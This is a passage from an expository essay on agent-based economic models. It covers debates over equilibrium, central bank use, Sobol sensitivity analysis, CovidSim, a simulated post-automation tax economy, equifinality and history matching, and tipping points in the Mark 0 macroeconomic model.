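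This comparison gives reason to doubt both approaches. Farmer's better answer is that agent-based models can use records of individual households and firms, which contain far more information than national totals. The Washington group set parameters this way, from census data and price quotes, but many other models still rely on totals.

Another objection is that the behaviour rules are ad hoc. Farmer accepts that this is a disadvantage but says modellers can base their rules on evidence. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona add that similar choices are hidden in mainstream models, in the functions their agents maximise. They recommend testing whether each assumption improves forecasts and dropping those that don't. Simple rules may also sometimes be more than a convenience. Choi and Choi cite a large economic simulation by Di Domenico and colleagues in which agents trained by reinforcement learning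 could end up with fairly simple rules.

The deepest disagreement is about equilibrium. In an equilibrium model, the modeller cannot give an agent a rule that the agent would gain by abandoning. When Farmer's group presented its leverage cycle to the OECD, a discussant from the Bank for International Settlements pointed out that the cycle would never occur if the model's bank had rational expectations. Farmer agreed, but asked whether anyone believed that investors before 2008 had understood what was coming. He considers equilibrium a good guide to simple problems, such as noughts and crosses, but useless for chess, where nobody can calculate it.

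Axtell and Farmer present agent-based models mainly as a complement to conventional ones. They argue that economists often assume things like perfect rationality to make the mathematics solvable, and that simulation lets them relax these assumptions one by one. Agents may still reach an equilibrium, but the modeller doesn't have to impose it. Where the two approaches compete, they expect economists to choose between them on the evidence, and they call for a more serious effort to collect it. That standard is fair, but it means a realistic-looking rule is no advantage unless it improves a prediction or explains something a simpler rule cannot.

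The objection about equilibrium remains strongest for policy advice because of the Lucas critique. A model with fixed rules cannot show how firms would get around a new limit. Farmer suggests training learning agents separately under the old and new policies. He admits that different learning methods may give different answers, so the results would still depend on the modeller's choices, but of learning method rather than rules.

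### How far central banks use the models

Borsos and colleagues cite research from 24 central banks, but these banks rely on agent-based models less than that count suggests. The survey includes a study if at least one author worked at the bank, and it covers network models and system-wide stress tests that other researchers might classify differently. Central banks have disclosed using the models in policy much less often, and the survey's examples come from five of them: the European Central Bank and the central banks of the UK, Hungary, Canada and Spain.

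Central banks use the models mostly to study risks to the financial system. The Bank of England drew on its housing model, among other evidence, in a 2023 analysis of landlords' mortgages. In his history of the models at the Bank, Romain Plassard found that they had informed only its macroprudential policy, which aims to keep the whole financial system stable, and not its decisions on interest rates. Hungary's central bank has used its housing model to examine lending limits, family subsidies and building costs. Since 2016, it has also published results from a stress test that includes contagion between banks.

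The Bank of Canada has gone furthest in using agent-based models for monetary policy. It was the first central bank to formally include them in its modelling strategy, but it classes them as specialty models, for economic structures too complex for its core model. They were particularly informative during the COVID-19 lockdowns and the supply shortages that followed.

Academic economists have been slower to accept agent-based models. Farmer wrote in 2025 that US economics departments had essentially no agent-based modellers and that top journals almost never published such work, although his survey with Axtell appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* that year. He sees a vicious circle in which large models need large teams, but funders want better forecasts before they pay for them. In the 2026 version of their survey, Borsos and colleagues still describe the models as complementary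 tools with substantial room for improvement.

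## Which assumptions drive the result?

Even the models central banks use contain inputs that nobody has measured. Sensitivity analysis shows which of these inputs change the result and are therefore worth measuring or arguing about.

### One input at a time

Testing assumptions by changing one input at a time misses the combined effect of inputs that work together. In Nagaraj and Lee's contagion model, a compromise can spread widely only if the branching ratio *R* is above 1. Four links per agent and a 20% chance of infection per link give *R* = 0.8. Raising either input alone by a fifth gives 0.96, so outbreaks still die out, and a modeller who tried only these two changes might dismiss both inputs. Raising both by a fifth gives *R* = 1.15, and one compromised agent then has a 25% chance of starting an outbreak that reaches a quarter of a large fleet.

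Changing one input at a time from a baseline covers a smaller share of the possible combinations as the number of inputs grows. With ten inputs, each set either low or high, it covers 11 of 1,024 combinations.

Morris screening changes one input at a time from many random starting points. If an input's effect varies between starting points, the input either interacts with another input or has a nonlinear effect of its own. The modeller can't tell which, or which other input is involved. Rohr and Nardini (2025), in *A novel sensitivity analysis method for agent-based models*, warn that Morris screening ignores interactions. This slightly overstates the problem, because the method can show that an interaction may be present.

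### Dividing up the variance

Global sensitivity analysis varies all uncertain inputs together. In the standard version, which the mathematician Ilya Sobol developed, the modeller gives each input a range, draws values independently from these ranges, and divides the variance of the output *Y* into parts:

Var(*Y*) = Σ *V<sub>i</sub>* + Σ *V<sub>ij</sub>* + … + *V*<sub>12…*k*</sub>.

*V<sub>i</sub>* is the variance that input *i* causes by itself. *V<sub>ij</sub>* is the variance that inputs *i* and *j* cause in combination, beyond their separate effects. The later terms cover combinations of three or more inputs.

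The first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance that an input causes by itself:

*S<sub>i</sub>* = Var(E[*Y* | *X<sub>i</sub>*]) / Var(*Y*).

E[*Y* | *X<sub>i</sub>*] is the output averaged over all values of the other inputs, with *X<sub>i</sub>* held at one value. Learning the true value of *X<sub>i</sub>* would reduce the output's variance by the share *S<sub>i</sub>* on average.

The total-effect index also includes every interaction that involves the input:

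*S<sub>Ti</sub>* = E[Var(*Y* | *X*<sub>~*i*</sub>)] / Var(*Y*),

where *X*<sub>~*i*</sub> stands for all the inputs except *X<sub>i</sub>*. This is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if somebody knew every input except *X<sub>i</sub>*. A modeller can fix an input with a total effect near zero anywhere in its range without changing the result. For the same reason, data on the output cannot reveal that input's true value.

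### Two inputs that matter only together

Suppose *Y* = *X*<sub>1</sub> × *X*<sub>2</sub>, and each input is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The natural baseline is the middle of each range, where both inputs are zero. Changing *X*<sub>1</sub> alone gives *X*<sub>1</sub> × 0 = 0, and changing *X*<sub>2</sub> alone also gives 0, so varying one input at a time shows no effect on *Y*.

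The first-order indices are also zero. At any fixed value of *X*<sub>1</sub>, the average output is *X*<sub>1</sub> times the average of *X*<sub>2</sub>, which is zero. This average is the same for every value of *X*<sub>1</sub>, so its variance is zero. The same argument applies to *X*<sub>2</sub>.

The total effects are very different. Each input has a variance of 1/3 and an average of zero, so Var(*Y*) = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If *X*<sub>2</sub> is fixed and *X*<sub>1</sub> varies, the output has a variance of *X*<sub>2</sub>²/3. The average of *X*<sub>2</sub>² is 1/3, so the average variance is 1/9, and

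*S*<sub>*T*1</sub> = (1/9) / (1/9) = 1.

By symmetry, *S*<sub>*T*2</sub> is also 1. The two total effects add up to 2 because the interaction counts towards both.

The indices depend on the inputs' ranges as well as the formula. If both inputs lie between 0 and 2 instead, each alone explains 43% of the variance and the interaction only 14%. If an overconfident modeller gives an input too narrow a range, that input will look unimportant.

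### Estimating the indices

Few simulations have a formula that allows such a calculation, so modellers estimate the indices from runs:

1. Draw *N* random combinations of inputs and list them in table *A*. Draw another *N* for table *B*.
2. For each input *i*, copy table *A* but take the values of input *i* from table *B*.
3. Run the model on every row of every table.
4. Compare the outputs row by row.

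Write *f*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) for the output from row *j* of table *A*, and *f*(*A<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup>) for the output from the same row of the copy. Common estimates are

*S<sub>Ti</sub>* ≈ (1/2*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [*f*(*A<sub>j</sub>*) − *f*(*A<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup>)]² / Var(*Y*),

*S<sub>i</sub>* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *f*(*B<sub>j</sub>*) [*f*(*A<sub>j</sub>*<sup>(*i*)</sup>) − *f*(*A<sub>j</sub>*)] / Var(*Y*).

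The total-effect estimate compares two runs that differ only in input *i*. The first-order estimate compares runs from *B* with runs from the copy. These runs share only input *i*, so their outputs are correlated only if that input has an effect by itself.

In the product example, a row of *A* might be (0.5, 0.8) and the same row of *B* might be (−0.3, 0.2). For *X*<sub>1</sub>, replacing 0.5 with −0.3 changes the output from 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to −0.3 × 0.8 = −0.24. Half the squared difference is about 0.205, and the average of this quantity over many rows approaches 1/9.

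With *k* inputs, this scheme needs *N*(*k* + 2) combinations. For their model of tumour growth, Rohr and Nardini varied ten inputs with *N* = 512, which took 512 × 12 = 6,144 combinations. If a model also needs several random seeds, the cost multiplies. Ten inputs, 1,000 base samples and 20 seeds require

1,000 × 12 × 20 = 240,000 runs,

or 167 days on one computer at a minute per run.

Modellers therefore often calculate the indices on a surrogate model, as in *Gaussian Process Emulation for Exploring Complex Infectious Disease Models*, where running the epidemic simulation directly would have taken too much computation. The surrogate must be able to represent interactions. An additive surrogate, which sums a separate effect for each input, would show no effects in the product example. *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models* (Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud, 2016)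 uses additive surrogates, so it reports only first-order indices.

### Random seeds

Because a model's output varies from seed to seed, so do its Sobol indices. Modellers often average the output over the seeds first and then calculate one set of indices. Hart and colleagues show that this can hide an input completely. In their example,

*Y* = *μ* + *σW*,

where *W* is a random draw that averages zero and depends on the seed. In a trading model, *μ* might be the average return and *σ* the volatility. Averaged over the seeds, *W* disappears, the output is just *μ*, and the index of *σ* is zero. But suppose *μ* lies between 0 and 1, *σ* lies between 1 and 2, and *W* follows a standard bell curve. Calculated for one seed at a time, the index of *σ* is 50% when *W* = 1 and 80% when *W* = 2, and it averages 34%.

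Averaging over seeds first is a poor choice for studying crashes, because an input can make crashes more common without changing the average outcome. A modeller can instead analyse the share of runs that crash, or the worst loss across all seeds. A modeller can also treat the seed as another input with its own sensitivity index, as in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*. A large index for the seed means that much of the variation in the outcome is due to chance.

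### Sudden changes

*From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (Saves, Mastio and colleagues, April 2026) tests a step-by-step workflow for models with tipping points. It uses a simple simulation of foxes that hunt bandicoots, which are small marsupials. The simulation has 13 inputs and three possible outcomes: both species die out, only the bandicoots survive, or the two coexist.

The first stage covered 650 combinations of inputs, with five seeds each. A linear model, which gives each input a constant separate effect, explained 43% of the variance in outcomes. The share of grassland open to hunters explained the most, about 26%. A decision tree showed a tipping point when this share reached roughly 31%. Above that share, both species usually died out if the hunting quota for bandicoots was over 18%.

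Saves and colleagues then narrowed the ranges of three inputs to exclude the regions where extinction was nearly certain, and ran 650 new combinations of inputs with 20 seeds each. The linear model now explained only 12.9% of the variance. They trained a neural network to approximate the simulation and calculated Sobol indices for its predicted probability of coexistence. Interactions between inputs accounted for 69% of the variance in this probability.

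| Input | Linear model | First-order index | Total effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy bandicoots gain from eating | 0.1% | 7.6% | 45.9% |
| Share of grassland open to hunters | 3.0% | 4.7% | 38.7% |
| Energy foxes gain from eating | 2.9% | 2.2% | 28.6% |
| Hunting quota for foxes | 4.1% | 2.1% | 21.8% |

The linear model ranked the fox quota first and made the bandicoots' energy gain look irrelevant, although that gain has the largest total effect. Part of the contrast arises because the linear model was fitted to individual runs, including their random noise, while the surrogate's probabilities are smooth. The surrogate also predicted the outcome of only 80% of runs correctly, though chance would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 90%.

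The 69% applies only to the narrowed ranges, not to the whole model. Saves and colleagues removed the regions where a single input could decide the outcome, which made interactions more important among the remaining combinations. This is sensible if the aim is to understand the boundary between survival and collapse.

Average outcomes at the boundary also take the most runs to estimate. Estimating an average to within *ε* with 95% confidence takes about (1.96*s*/*ε*)² runs, where *s* is the standard deviation between runs with different random seeds. With *ε* = 0.1, Saves and colleagues calculated that a typical combination needed about 20 runs. If half the runs end in coexistence, scored as 1, and half in extinction, scored as 0, then *s* = 0.5 and the number rises to 96.

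Indices calculated over the whole range of inputs can still hide that different inputs matter on each side of a boundary. Rohr and Nardini therefore sort simulations into groups with similar results and compare the inputs that produced each group. Their method ranked the tumour model's inputs similarly to Sobol indices and also showed which values led to each of four typical growth patterns.

### Rules as inputs

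The choice of a behaviour rule can also be an input. Suppose nobody knows whether the agents in the server model use old loads to pick the emptier server or toss coins, and both rules seem equally likely. Under the old-loads rule, *p*, the share of agents that reconsider, could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The settled load on the busier server, 100/(2 − *p*), then averages 69 jobs and has a variance of 195. Under the coin-toss rule, the busier server averages 54 jobs and *p* has no effect.

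Across both rules, the choice of rule explains 38% of the variance by itself, *p* explains 31%, and their interaction explains the remaining 31%. But these shares depend on the probability the modeller assigns to each rule. If coin-tossing were nine times as likely as the alternative, *p* by itself would explain only 5%. Surveys and logs can supply a range for a numerical parameter, but modellers rarely have evidence for the probability of a rule.

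In *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model* (October 2026), Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues deal with a larger case of this kind. Their model of wheat farming has 14 inputs, some of which exist only after certain choices. For example, the size of the third dose of fertiliser means nothing unless the farmer fertilises three times. They consider Sobol indices ill-posed for such inputs because the usual sampling scheme combines values freely, which produces farms that cannot exist. The server example shows that the indices still work if the program can ignore an unused input, but they fail if the scheme schedules a harvest before the sowing.

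Pianet and colleagues measure whether simulations with similar inputs also have similar outputs, rather than dividing up variance. Two farmers who both skip the third dose count as identical on that input, while a farmer who applies it counts as completely different from one who skips it. The analysis used 5,000 farming plans, each simulated over ten years of weather.

| Dose of fertiliser | Share of plans that include it | Influence on yield over all plans | Influence adjusted for how often plans include it |
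| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 75% | 19.0% | 6.6% |
| Second | 50% | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| Third | 25% | 8.7% | 28.0% |

The adjustment reverses the ranking. Across all plans, the third dose matters least because most farmers never apply it, but it matters most among those who do. The unadjusted figures suit an official interested in farming as a whole, and the adjusted ones suit a farmer who has already decided to fertilise three times. The adjustment divides each figure by the square of the share of plans that include the dose, so it multiplies any sampling error for the third dose by 16 before rescaling.

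Pianet and colleagues replaced the simulated farmers, who react to weather and soil, with farmers who carry out a fixed list of operations on fixed dates. Despite the paper's title, the analysis therefore does not vary the farmers' decision rules. It shows which actions affect the harvest, but not how the harvest would change under a different rule for reacting to rain. The same shortcut would be worse in a model of AI traders, because a fixed list of trades would remove the reactions that cause a crash.

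### CovidSim

CovidSim, from Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London, simulates how individual people infect one another. The UK government relied partly on it for its COVID-19 policy in March and April 2020. *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues, 2021) examined how uncertain inputs affected the model's predictions.

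The program has 940 inputs, so the usual scheme with 1,000 base samples would need 942,000 combinations. After discussions with the Imperial team, the researchers selected 60 of the most critical inputs and changed them in increments of up to 20%, according to *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions*, a page by CWI, the Dutch research institute where Edeling worked. They could do this only because Ferguson's team had published the code.

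The COVID-19 simulation's predictions were most sensitive to 19 inputs. Medical Xpress' *Researchers find substantial uncertainties in COVID-19 pandemic simulations* (2021) reports that three of these caused half of the overall variation: the disease's latency period, the delay before an infected person self-isolates, and the effectiveness of social distancing. The article describes them as three of 940 inputs, but the researchers varied only 60. The other 880 may have little effect on the predictions, but the researchers assumed this and did not test it in this analysis.

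Even if perfect knowledge of the three inputs halved the prediction's variance, the standard deviation, which measures the typical error in the prediction's own units, would fall by only 29%.

The three inputs also call for different responses. The latency period is a biological fact that researchers can measure more precisely. Governments can influence how soon people isolate and how well they keep their distance, so a large index for either of these inputs may indicate a useful policy as well as a gap in knowledge. In the server model, an operator can similarly influence *p* by limiting how many agents reconsider at once.

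Edeling and colleagues found that the model magnified uncertainty in the 19 inputs by up to 300%. Its predictions also differed substantially from what happened, even after the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the inputs. Sobol indices cannot detect this kind of error, because they divide the variation in the model's own output among its inputs, and a process the model leaves out has no index.

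### Taxes in an automated economy

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (June 2026), Wossnig asks which taxes a government could use if AI and robots did most of the work. The model has 2,000 households, one firm, a government and the rest of the world. It is stock-flow consistent, which means that every payment is also somebody's income. Some households earn higher returns on their wealth than others for years at a time, which gradually concentrates wealth.

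Machines take over tasks on a schedule that Wossnig sets in advance. By the end, robots do about 95% of routine tasks and AI does about 99% of cognitive ones. Competition drives down the profit on robots, but the owner of the AI charges a licence fee worth a quarter of the value that cognitive work produces, or about 13% of the economy's output. If the owner is abroad, the fee leaves the country and the firm that pays it can deduct it from its taxable profit.

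| Policy when the AI owner is abroad | Rate | Revenue as a share of output | Foreign share of capital at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tax on AI or robots | – | 0% | 69% |
| Tax on income from robots | 15% | 1.5% | 64% |
| Levy on AI revenue | 10% | 3.7% | 51% |
| Tax on the licence fee as it leaves, paid out to citizens | 30% | 4.0% | 40% |

Wossnig presents these rankings as conditional. If the AI owner lives in the country, an ordinary wealth tax can reach the fee, but if the owner is abroad, the government needs one of the last two taxes in the table. The choice between those two depends on the government's goal, since taxing the fee and paying the money to citizens leaves the least inequality, while the levy raises money the government can save.

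The ownership figures also depend on what the foreign owner does with the fee. In the basic version, the owner can spend it only on assets in the host country and ends up with about 70% of that country's capital. If the owner takes the whole fee home as goods, the foreign share falls to zero, but the host country's output drops to about 70% of its level in the basic version.

The revenue ranking also depends on the tax rates. The fee is 13.2% of output in that scenario, so a 30% tax on it must raise about 4.0% of output. For each percentage point of tax, the robot tax raises 0.10% of output and the tax on the fee raises 0.13%, a much smaller difference than the one between the totals in the table. The levy raises more per point because it applies to both the fee and the value that AI produces. Wossnig's claim that the robot tax misses the fee is correct within the model, but it follows from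 how he defines the two taxes, so a simulation isn't needed to show it.

For the Sobol analysis, Wossnig used an earlier version of the economy, with a wealth tax and no AI licence fee. He varied eight inputs with a base sample of 64, in about 1,150 runs. That number of runs matches a larger version of the usual sampling scheme, which also estimates interactions between pairs of inputs, with one run per combination of input values.

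| Input | Total effect on inequality of wealth |
| --- | --- |
| How much returns differ between households | 0.61 |
| How long those differences last | 0.24 |
| Turnover of households | 0.11 |
| Spending out of wealth | 0.07 |
| Tax avoidance; moving wealth abroad | 0.05–0.06 each |

Wossnig finds this reassuring, because tax avoidance and capital flight are the hardest inputs to measure and seem to matter little. But he acknowledges that their indices are imprecise. Some first-order estimates were negative, which is impossible for a share of variance, and a separate analysis of the same size put the two inputs near 0.13. He still calls them an order of magnitude less important than differences in returns. That would be true if their indices were 0.05, but at 0.13 they have about a fifth of the effect. More base samples would resolve the discrepancy.

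The ease with which machines can replace workers had a total effect of about 1.0 on the government's wealth or debt. The public finances in this scenario therefore depend almost entirely on this one input, whose value economists dispute.

The Sobol analysis does not cover the inputs behind the AI results, such as the size of the licence fee and the share of displaced workers who become unemployed. Wossnig varied these one at a time. Unemployment changed by more than 20 percentage points as the share rose from 10% to 50%. The share's effect must depend on how many workers AI displaces and how many new tasks appear, so these inputs interact, as in the product example. The interaction also appears in Wossnig's scenarios, where unemployment approaches half the workforce when no new tasks appear and the share is high, but stays between 10% and 20% when new tasks are common and the share is moderate.

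Sobol indices would not directly test a ranking of taxes, because an input can cause most of the variance in foreign ownership while affecting every policy equally, without changing their order. Wossnig varied one input, the fee, from 10% to 40% of the value of cognitive work, and the order stayed the same. A fuller test would sample all the inputs together, run every policy on each draw with the same seeds, and count how often the order changes. If the levy left less capital in foreign hands than the robot tax in 990 of 1,000 draws, that ranking would be much more reliable than any of the ownership figures, and the other ten draws would show which combinations of assumptions can reverse it.

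## What if several different models fit the same data?

After calibrating a model, a modeller may find that different parameter values, or entirely different rules, reproduce the same data equally well. This is called equifinality.

The term "equifinality" has a long history in the study of landforms, where different processes can produce similar valleys. Keith Beven, a hydrologist at Lancaster University, adopted it for environmental modelling in 1993. In *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (Beven, 2005), he argues that hydrologists should stop searching for the single best model of a river, because many others fit almost as well and the best-fitting model often changes with the period the data cover.

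Several models can fit the same data partly because errors can cancel out. If a model predicts too little river flow after a dry spell, a modeller can correct it by assuming that more rain fell than the gauges recorded. This may leave too much water in the simulated soil, which the modeller can correct by assuming less rain in later storms. Beven thinks even perfect equations would have this problem if the rainfall and flow measurements contain errors.

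Equifinality can occur within one model, when different sets of parameter values fit the same data. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) demonstrates this with artificial observations generated by a climate model with known parameter values. The four best fits reproduced the clouds almost perfectly, but most of their parameter values were far from the true ones. Models with different rules can also fit the same data, which is harder to detect because somebody has to think of the rival rule first.

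### Two rules with the same loads

The two-server example can illustrate both forms. In model A, one agent in ten reconsiders at each step and moves if the other server had fewer jobs one step ago. In model B, every agent reconsiders at each step, but those on the busier server have only a 10% chance of moving. In both models, each agent on the busier server has a 10% chance of leaving, and that server eventually carries about 53 jobs.

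Suppose the operator can buy a faster data feed. Every agent would then reconsider at every step, but still using loads that are one step old. Model A predicts that loads will swing between 0 and 100, leaving 40 jobs undone at every step if each server can process 60. Model B predicts no change, because its agents already reconsider at every step. The operator can't determine from the load records whether to buy the feed.

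If each agent's choice is a separate random draw, the two models also produce the same random variation, so no amount of load records could tell them apart. If model A instead picked exactly ten agents at each step, the number leaving the busier server would have a standard deviation of about 1.5, compared with 2.2 in model B. About fifty steps would then be enough to distinguish the models.

Both models are special cases of a more general one. As before, *p* is the share of agents that reconsider. Let *m* be the chance that an agent moves if it reconsiders and finds the other server emptier. An agent on the busier server then leaves with probability *pm*, so every combination with *pm* = 0.1 fits the records equally well. With the new feed, *p* becomes 1 and the busier server's load settles at 100/(2 − *m*).

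| *p* before the feed | *m* | Busier server before | Busier server after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (model B) | 0.1 | 52.6 | 52.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 52.6 | 55.6 |
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 52.6 | 60 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 52.6 | 66.7 |
| 0.1 (model A) | 1 | 52.6 | 100 |

### When more data can help

A parameter is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would reveal its value. The load records identify *pm*, but not *p* or *m* separately. *Assessing parameter identifiability in compartmental dynamic models using a computational approach*, a study of epidemic models, notes that a parameter may be unidentifiable because the data are uninformative or because of the model's structure. More readings can solve the first problem but not the second, which is the one the server operator has. Like Carrella, the researchers recommend testing on simulated data first, and advise against basing public health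 decisions on estimates of parameters that fail the test.

Data can sometimes distinguish between rival rules. *Identifiability and model selection frameworks for models of high-grade glioma response* tested 11 models of how brain tumours respond to treatment. Researchers simulated tumours with each model, then tried to identify which model had produced each one. They were right in 82% of cases, but in only 69.8% for the hardest model to identify. In about two thirds of the mistakes, they chose a model that shared the true model's assumptions about how well treatment works, so these mistakes were less likely to lead to the wrong treatment. The test was easier than a real case because the true model was always among the candidates.

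### Keeping every acceptable model

Beven's main response to equifinality is to keep every model that fits acceptably and make predictions with all of them. The modeller sets limits around each observation in advance, generates many random combinations of parameters, and rejects any whose output falls outside the limits. In this method, called GLUE, the surviving models that fit better get more weight in the prediction. Critics object that these weights are subjective, so the resulting prediction ranges are not true probabilities. Beven replies that standard statistical methods assume the model is correct, which is rarely true of a river model.

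Keeping every model that fits the data can take a lot of computing. In 1968, the geophysicist Frank Press tested five million models of the Earth's interior against measurements such as the travel times of seismic waves. Six passed, but three of those turned out to be physically implausible. The standard model of the time failed. Setting the limits for acceptance also requires judgement. Researchers modelling algae in a Dutch lake had to widen their limits by 50% before any version of their simplest model passed. Beven thinks modellers may learn more from rejecting every model than from accepting one, because it shows that something in the model or data is wrong.

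In *Assessing model equifinality for robust policy analysis in complex socio-environmental systems*, Williams, Guikema and colleagues (2020) measured how much equifinality matters for policy. They used an agent-based model of small farms to compare ways of making farmers more resilient. They used a search algorithm to look for calibrations that fitted the data well but differed from one another as much as possible. The policies had consistent effects across all of these calibrations, which is stronger evidence than the same result from one calibration.

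In other cases, models that fit the data about equally well can give widely different forecasts. *Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (2024) shows this by comparing 500 calibrated models for each of several records of species' abundance. Two models of a three-species community had very similar parameter values (a correlation of 0.9) but gave different forecasts for two of the species after three time steps. Two others had very different values but made similar forecasts. A modeller therefore has to compare the predictions of the best-fitting models as well as their parameters.

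The set of acceptable models also doesn't show which prediction is most likely. In *Genetic algorithms for under-identified models* (2020), a modeller who blogs as carrknight makes this objection to the study by Williams and colleagues. The study's graphs highlight the median prediction, as if every calibration were equally likely to be right, but the algorithm chose the calibrations for their diversity. In the server table, the median load after the feed is 60 jobs. Adding two rows with *m* at 0.12 and 0.15 would lower it to 55.6 without adding any information about the agents.

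As one alternative, carrknight suggests trusting only conclusions that hold in every acceptable model. In every server model in the table, the busier server soon has no more than 51 jobs if agents act one at a time and see current loads. An operator could therefore choose this remedy without knowing which model is right. Larger models may have no useful conclusion that holds in every version.

Modelers can also use outside evidence as a Bayesian prior, as Semochkina and Walsh (2025) do for disease models in *Incorporating Additional Evidence as Prior Information to Resolve Non‐Identifiability*. For example, the developer might know that the agents rarely move when they reconsider. The conclusion would then depend on the developer being right, since the load records could not correct a mistake about *m*.

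### Ruling out values by history matching

History matching searches for the parameter values that the data cannot yet rule out. For each combination of values *x*, the modeller calculates an implausibility:

*I*(*x*) = |observed value − predicted value| / √(*V*<sub>obs</sub> + *V*<sub>model</sub> + *V*<sub>chance</sub> + *V*<sub>surrogate</sub>).

The four variances represent measurement error, the model's known shortcomings, variation between random seeds, and the error of the surrogate model that replaces most of the full runs. *A Semi-Automatic Method for History Matching using Sequential Monte Carlo* (2017) suggests rejecting values with an implausibility above 3. If there are several outputs, the modeller can use the largest implausibility, as in *Emulation and History Matching using the hmer Package* (2022). The modeller then runs the full model at some of the remaining values, fits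 a more accurate surrogate there and repeats the process.

Suppose an average of 5.3 agents leave the busier server at each step, and the combined standard deviation is 0.5. A combination of *p* and *m* that predicts ten departures has an implausibility of 4.7/0.5 = 9.4, so the operator rejects it. The operator keeps combinations that predict between 3.8 and 6.8 departures, for which *pm* is between about 0.07 and 0.13. This rules out seven-eighths of all combinations. But the rest predict anything from 52 to 100 jobs on the busier server after the new feed, so the operator is no closer to a decision.

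The result depends on the variance allowed for the model's shortcomings, which modellers set largely by judgement. If the variance is too small, history matching may reject every combination, and if it is too large, the method rejects almost none. History matching can also test only the rules that somebody has written down. *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025), which applies the method to an epidemic model called Covasim, points out that the range of possible rules is far larger than the range of parameter values, and perhaps infinite.

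### Patterns at several levels

Ecologists often require a model to match several patterns at different levels, such as the behaviour of individual animals and the size of the whole population. *Empirically Grounded Agent-Based Models of Innovation Diffusion* (2016) traces this approach, known as pattern-oriented modelling, to a 2005 paper by Grimm and colleagues. Modellers use the patterns to help choose both the rules and the parameter values.

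One pattern in the behaviour of individual agents can do more to distinguish models than several aggregate patterns. Models A and B both match the average load, the number of agents leaving and how often the busier server changes, because these all depend on *pm*. A log of when each agent reconsiders would distinguish the models immediately, because it would have about ten entries per step in model A and a hundred in model B. The log would have to record actual decisions, since an agent might download the loads at every step but seldom use them.

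Such data may be expensive or private, and they do not always help. Beven reports that measurements from many places within a river's catchment did disappointingly little to reduce equifinality, the problem of different models fitting the same data equally well. A model may need different parameter values for each place to match the local measurements, so adding data can also add unknowns.

### The experiment on which the models disagree

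An operator who can intervene can run an experiment to tell the models apart. The operator can list the possible experiments, simulate each one with every acceptable model, and choose the experiment where the models' predictions differ most relative to random variation. Recording the loads for another month would not help, because both models predict the same loads. Turning on the feed for everyone would distinguish the models in one step, but might leave 40 jobs undone.

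A smaller trial would be safer. The operator could prompt ten randomly chosen agents to reconsider, repeat this ten times with pauses in between, and track what they do. About 53 of the hundred prompts would go to agents on the busier server. All 53 should lead to a move in model A, but only about five in model B. Even in model A, a trial would raise the busier server's load to only about 57 jobs on average, which is within its capacity.

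The share of these agents that move is also an estimate of *m*, so the trial can distinguish between the other models in the table. The feed is safe if *m* is at most one third. Near that value, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.06, so the operator would need more trials if the true *m* is close to one third. The trial also assumes that agents respond to a prompt as they would to the feed. For a market crash, it may be impossible to reproduce the conditions that matter in a small experiment.

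### Tipping points in simulated economies

Macroeconomic models have many more parameters than the server model, but only a few combinations of them may matter much. *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent-Based models* (Gualdi, Tarzia and colleagues, 2013) studies a simulated economy called Mark I, in which firms borrow from a bank to pay wages. Unemployment stayed low as the bank's basic interest rate rose, then jumped to 100% when the rate reached 2.1%. When credit is expensive, firms borrow less than they need to hire workers, but they can still fire workers freely. Beyond the tipping point, they no longer replace the jobs they cut, and demand collapses along with employment.

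The 2.1% depends on the model's other settings, such as how quickly firms adjust prices and production, and is not a forecast for any real economy. Two versions of the economy with different settings could have equally low unemployment at the same interest rate while one was much closer to collapse. That difference would determine whether a rise in interest rates was safe, but data from calm years would show little sign of it.

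Gualdi and colleagues then built a simpler version, Mark 0, with nine parameters besides the number of firms. They report that only two of these affect its general behaviour: how quickly firms hire compared with how quickly they fire, and how much debt a firm can have before it goes bankrupt. If hiring is too slow, everyone ends up unemployed. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the debt limit. A low limit leads to lasting unemployment, a high one to full employment, and one in between to nearly full employment with sudden crises.

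Their results suggest that a third parameter also matters. It is the probability that households, rather than other firms, bear the cost of a bankruptcy. In their tests, the crises disappeared when this probability was 0.81 or less.

Naumann-Woleske, Knicker and colleagues (2021) looked for the important parameters more systematically in *Exploration of the Parameter Space in Macroeconomic Models*. They changed each parameter of a 14-parameter version of Mark 0 slightly and measured how the output changed. From these results, they calculated a matrix whose eigenvectors are directions in parameter space, each of which may change several parameters together. Moving a short distance *d* in a direction with eigenvalue *λ* changes the output by about

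½*λd*²,

measured as half the average squared difference. The output changes a lot in "stiff" directions, which have large eigenvalues, and very little in "sloppy" ones.

In Mark 0, two directions had much larger eigenvalues than the rest, most of which were about 100,000 times smaller than the largest. A parameter change in the sloppiest direction would have to be about 300 times as large as one in the stiffest direction to change the output by the same amount. Estimating the parameters as precisely in the sloppiest direction as in the stiffest would take 100,000 times as much data. Six conventional macroeconomic models were also sloppy, but in the three fitted to data, the stiff directions mostly involved the outside shocks.

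In Mark 0, the stiff directions generally pointed towards the nearest tipping point. One step in the stiffest direction turned full employment into lasting unemployment, while a step of the same length in the sloppiest direction changed almost nothing. The analysis also found an important parameter that Gualdi and colleagues had missed, the share of their money that households spend.

Naumann-Woleske and colleagues used this to design a search that repeatedly moves in one of the two stiffest directions. Calculating the directions at one point took about 45 minutes on a desktop processor. They say the search recovers all of the model's known types of behaviour, but when all 14 parameters could vary, one search missed full employment and another never left the regime of lasting unemployment.

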